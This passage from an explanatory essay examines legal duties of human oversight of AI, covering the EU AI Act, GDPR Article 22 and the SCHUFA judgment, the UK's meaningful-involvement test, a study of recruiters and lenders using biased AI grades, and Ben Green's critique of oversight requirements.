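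Nineteen known faults in a million lines is a good result, especially since the new version also fixes 128 older bugs. Besides running the tests, the team did further security reviews after merging the code, fed the program huge numbers of random inputs, and offered a preview version before the official release.

Few projects start with such a good substitute for reading the code. Bun had a working original to copy and a large test suite that existed before the agents started, so a misunderstanding by the agents could not also distort the tests. When an agent builds something new and writes the tests as well, both can contain the same mistake, and someone has to know what the program should do to catch it. Sumner had written the first version of Bun by hand in a year, and could recognise when the translation had gone wrong.

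## The European Union's legal duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a medical diagnosis, although the duty does not apply yet. Article 14 describes the duty, and Article 26 covers the organisations that use the systems. Jarred Sumner was under no legal requirement about how to supervise the AI agents that rewrote Bun.

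Both articles concern high-risk systems, which include AI in critical areas of education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Suppose a software firm sells a bank a tool that ranks job applicants, and a recruiter at the bank uses the ranking to decide whom to interview. The firm is the provider, the bank is the deployer and the recruiter is the overseer.

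### What Article 14 requires

Under paragraph 1 of the current text of the European Commission's *Article 14*, the software firm must design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, which includes giving them a suitable interface.

Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both when the tool is used as intended and when it is misused in ways the firm could reasonably foresee. Oversight is meant especially for risks that remain after the firm has met the Act's other requirements. The recruiter is therefore a last check on errors that earlier safeguards missed, which are likely to be the hardest to notice.

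Under paragraph 3, the amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The provider builds some measures into the system where technically feasible, and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. For example, the software firm might display the reasons for each ranking and tell the bank to have a second recruiter read a sample of rejected applications.

Paragraph 4 lists five things the overseer must be able to do. The table shows them alongside the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed.

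| The overseer must be able to | Example for the recruiter | Related condition |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for malfunctions | Notices that the tool has started to rank everyone from one college last | Epistemic access |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Reads the file before accepting a low ranking | Self-control |
| Interpret its output correctly | Knows that a score of 80 is not an 80% chance of success in the job | Epistemic access |
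| Ignore, override or reverse its output | Interviews an applicant the tool ranked last | Causal power |
| Interrupt or stop it | Halts the ranking after finding a fault | Causal power |

None of the five abilities corresponds to the fourth condition, fitting intentions. A recruiter who prefers to hire men could have all five and use them to discriminate.

The provider has to enable these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 does not define "effectively" in paragraph 1 or set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A regulator could therefore accept a checklist as evidence of compliance or require a study of whether the recruiters catch errors.

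### Automation bias as a legal concept

Article 14 mentions automation bias, particularly for systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions. But it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Awareness may not be enough, since even physicians with AI training followed many of the errors planted in ChatGPT's output. A software firm could also argue that a warning in the manual meets the requirement.

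The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that this clause's focus on providers does not adequately address design and working context as causes of automation bias. They also argue that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce.

One difficulty is proof. If a rejected applicant claims that the recruiter deferred to a faulty ranking, the recruiter can reply that they read the file and agreed with the tool, and the bank's records would look the same either way. The applicant would have to show that the ranking was wrong, which is hard when reasonable recruiters can disagree about an applicant, and that the recruiter would have decided differently without it. To blame the software firm, the applicant would also have to show that the tool's design caused the deference, rather than the caseload the bank had set.

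Automation bias is much easier to show across many decisions than in one. If the bank deliberately put errors in the rankings and its recruiters accepted most of them, a regulator would have good evidence that oversight there was failing, though not proof of what happened to this applicant. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards supporting the Act refer to current research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers accountable, which is more practical than trying to prove the bias in each decision.

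### What the deployer must arrange

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the bank to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A recruiter with ten seconds for each application could reasonably say that this support was missing. But neither Article 26 nor California's law on insurance denials sets a minimum time for a review.

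The bank must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. If the bank has reason to think that the tool may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend the tool's use. This last duty works only if somebody recognises the malfunction. It could have mattered in Allegheny County, where hotline staff compensated for wrong scores for more than a year without anyone stopping the tool.

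Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Caution is justified because, in research cited in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022), London police judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

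The word "separately" matters because an officer who knows a colleague's decision may defer to it. If each of two officers would wrongly confirm 30% of false matches and they judge independently, both would confirm only 9%. If the second officer knows that the first has confirmed a match, and therefore goes along with 70% of the first officer's mistakes, both would confirm 21%. Even officers who never confer may make the same mistake, because they are looking at the same pair of similar faces.

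The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do some of the worst harm. It does not apply in these areas if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. For searches of recorded material, Article 26 keeps a weaker safeguard by barring police from basing a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output.

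### When the duties apply

Most of the AI Act applied from 2 August 2026. The oversight duties on uses such as hiring and lending were due to apply from the same date, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed them.

| System | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
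| AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market before those dates | Only after a significant change to their design |
| Systems already on the market and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

According to the regulation, the delay occurred because technical standards and the national authorities that will enforce the rules were late. Without standards, providers have little official guidance on what effective oversight involves. The regulation also adds Article 26 to the subjects on which the Commission must write guidelines, so these could cover the deployer's part of oversight as well as the provider's.

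Under the exemption for existing systems, a provider that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change. How much this matters for AI depends on what counts as a significant change. Vara updated its mammography models three times during the German screening study, and a provider that updates this often would need to know whether a routine update brings its product under Article 14.

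The same regulation weakened a rule on training. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy", and now they must take measures to support its development. Article 26 still separately requires trained overseers.

### Data protection law and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU law that already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

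Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of every high-risk system, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that no human takes part in. An organisation therefore has a reason to add a human reviewer, even a nominal one, to avoid the GDPR's restriction.

The Court of Justice of the European Union made one version of this escape harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the company what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

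The CJEU considered three conditions for an automated decision. There must be a decision, which the court interpreted broadly enough to include calculating a score. It must be based solely on automated processing, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was. It must also affect the person significantly, and the German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The CJEU concluded that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

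The judges also wanted to close a gap in people's rights. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of its score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally would not know it. Under the ruling, such scoring is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The German court had serious doubts about whether the national law on credit scoring provided one.

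A legal commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the outcome rests on a factual finding about how banks behave. The same score might not be a decision if lenders gave it less weight. This brings the legal test closer to whether human involvement makes a difference, but the share of low scores that lead to refusals is an imperfect measure of that. A bank might refuse 98% of low-scoring applicants because its staff defer to the score, or because those applicants also have low incomes and large debts. A researcher could separate these explanations by comparing applicants with similar finances but different scores.

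The judgment does not specify how often a bank must depart from a score before the score stops being decisive, or what a loan officer must do for a review to count. Under the judgment's reasoning, though, the ranking in the hiring example could itself be a decision if the bank's recruiters almost never interviewed anyone the tool ranked low.

### The United Kingdom's test of meaningful involvement

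The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed this part of it. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, in force since 5 February 2026. *Automated individual decision-making*, the section that contains them, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. For law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) applies the same test to decisions with adverse effects. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. Ministers may define by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

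The UK wording rules out a nominal reviewer more clearly than the word "solely" does, but the consequence of failing the test is milder. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describing a shift "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Outside special cases such as sensitive data, a British company may let software decide alone if it tells people about the decision and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

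The UK's approach could discourage token human review. A company in the EU can avoid a prohibition on automating a decision by adding a reviewer who approves everything, if nobody challenges the arrangement. A company in the UK has less reason to do this because it can automate the decision openly. But more people may have to challenge a decision before anyone examines their case, and many won't, as Cigna expected of the patients whose claims it denied.

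The ICO has not settled the details. Its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is draft guidance, published for consultation on 31 March. In May, ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) acknowledged evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Earlier ICO guidance, which Green quotes, warned that the rules still apply to a decision that a person has only "rubber-stamped".

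Green also notes that the ICO and a group of European regulators have treated very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that a decision is really automated. Such agreement is a reasonable prompt for an investigation, but it would make a poor rule because a company could comply by telling its reviewers to overrule the software more often, even if most of those overrides were wrong.

### The Commission's experiment with recruiters and lenders

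The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, has tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The researchers measured how well applicants would do a job by having them add up sets of four numbers for five minutes. They measured how applicants would treat a lender by giving each one a loan that tripled in value and letting them choose how much to repay.

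The researchers trained two kinds of AI on the results. The "generic" AI used the applicants' gender, nationality, age, education, income and interview score, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI ignored gender and nationality.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. One group decided alone, another saw grades from the fair AI and the third saw grades from the generic AI. Participants earned more if the applicants they chose added more sums or repaid more money. Participants with an AI saw how it graded each characteristic. The researchers also told them whether it used gender and nationality, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

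Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. They followed this discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one.

They did not follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, the reluctance to take an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. Yet the AI's weak influence was enough to reverse the direction of gender discrimination. For example, if recruiters choose the woman in 52 of 100 mixed-gender pairs and an AI shifts their choices five percentage points toward men, they choose the woman in 47. An override rate of about 45% would look like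 vigorous oversight, but it did not stop the AI's bias from affecting the decisions.

This is troubling for Article 14 because the participants had much of what paragraph 4 requires. They knew about the AI's bias, could see how it weighed each characteristic and were free to reject its advice. Their own preferences, which Article 14 does not address, also influenced their choices, about as much with either AI as without one.

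Participants also had a financial reason to accept discriminatory advice, because most would have earned more by following either AI completely than they did by making their own decisions. In interviews and workshops afterwards, 13 volunteers described a similar pressure at work. They saw themselves as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. This group is too small to show how common the pressure is, but their account is plausible because the employer both sets the hiring targets and appoints the overseer.

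The volunteers also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The experiment provided neither, so it does not show how well recruiters would do with both. The choices were also artificial, as recruiters rarely hire someone for adding up numbers. The European Commission's *Understanding the impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) nevertheless concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. The AI Act has other requirements besides oversight, but they have to prevent more of the discrimination if overseers do not correct the bias that remains.

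### Green's case against oversight requirements

The legal scholar Ben Green argues that the problem goes beyond badly drafted rules. Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents worldwide on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

In Green's view, none of these approaches works. Organisations may respond to a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Letting people override an algorithm does not help if they reject its good recommendations and accept its bad ones. Policies that require meaningful oversight mostly expect reviewers to be free to disagree, to understand the algorithm and to consider all the relevant information. But reviewers often make poor decisions about when to disagree,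 explanations can make them trust wrong answers more, and automation bias persists even after training. Oversight is also difficult because governments tend to adopt algorithms that predict better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check the predictions.

Green's second objection is that the requirement is itself harmful, because a promise of human review makes a flawed system seem safe enough to use. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court allowed judges to consider a score for the risk of reoffending as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning contradictory, because the score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, and then it needs to be reliable.

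A reviewer can also be blamed for other people's choices. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the technology companies blamed the investigators. The chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible, since they chose to deploy such a system.

The second objection is stronger than the first. Green relies on research showing that American judges often depart from risk scores in harmful ways, but the judge in the later randomised trial in Wisconsin generally did better than the score alone. Green also acknowledges that hotline staff in Allegheny County overrode many errors. People can sometimes oversee an algorithm, so the evidence does not support a general claim that they can't. It does support Green's narrower point that a government should not assume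 they can without testing it. Parts of the first objection have also become weaker since 2022, because the SCHUFA judgment and the UK test both make it harder to pass off a nominal reviewer as real oversight.

### Making institutions prove that oversight works

Green's alternative is institutional oversight, which puts the burden of proof on the agency that wants to use an algorithm. The agency would first have to explain in writing why the algorithm is appropriate. Green would ban some uses outright, including police facial recognition. For the rest, whether an algorithm is appropriate would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much the decision requires judgement about individual circumstances.

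| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm mainly or wholly decides | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

If the agency planned to have people work with the algorithm, it would also need evidence that this improved decisions and that people could oversee the algorithm as expected. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with members of the public and then with the professionals who would use the system. After introducing the system, the agency would monitor how staff responded to it, for instance by checking whether they overrode it more often for one racial group.

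The agency would then publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission before using surveillance technology.

This would have changed several of the cases described earlier. Utah, for example, would have needed evidence about how well physicians catch the AI's mistakes before allowing prescription renewals to begin, and its medical board would have learned of the plan in time to object. But laboratory results may not carry over to real work, and experiments with the public provide little evidence about experts who have other sources of information. Silent trials and seeded errors in the agency's own offices would be a better basis for the final decision.

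Making human decisions the default also has drawbacks. Staff who work without an algorithm make mistakes too, and Green's process would not require the agency to justify those mistakes. A long approval process would have delayed the benefits of a tool like Colorado's child-welfare score, which kept children out of hospital. An agency could limit the delay by running a small randomised trial as part of the process, as Colorado did.

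The AI Act requires public bodies to register their use of high-risk systems and bars them from using a system that its provider has failed to register, but no clause of Article 14 or 26 explicitly requires anyone to test people and the system together. The technical standards could still add such a test by defining a system that people can "effectively" oversee as one whose errors they have been shown to catch.

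### Rights, records and a responsible person

The best reply to Green is that a legal duty of oversight can be worthwhile even if it does not make decisions more accurate. *Better Together?* distinguishes the claim that overseers reduce bias and error from the claim that they make AI accountable because the law assigns oversight to a natural person. Someone who loses a job or a loan then has a person to question and an organisation to hold responsible.

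The duties in Article 26 support this. An applicant who knows that the bank used AI can ask about it, and the logs may help show what happened. The bank cannot simply blame the recruiter, because the law makes the bank responsible for choosing a competent overseer and providing authority and support. If the recruiter had no time to read the files, that is evidence against the bank. Such rights can have wide effects, as when OQ's request for her data led to a ruling on credit scoring across the EU.

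The protection usually helps only after the harm is done, and only people who know their rights and have time to use them. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short, given that Nick van Terheyden needed seven months to overturn Cigna's denial. The requirement also covers logs the system generates automatically, which may record what the AI recommended but not how long the recruiter spent on the file or what the recruiter looked at.

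These benefits do not require a person to approve every decision. A bank could name a responsible manager, keep full records, tell applicants that software made the first decision, and offer a prompt human review to anyone who asked. Article 14 gives banks some freedom to do this because, outside biometric identification, it does not require a person to approve each output. Article 22 of the GDPR gives them much less, since removing the approver can make the decision unlawful. A bank therefore has a legal reason to keep its reviewers even if they catch almost no errors.
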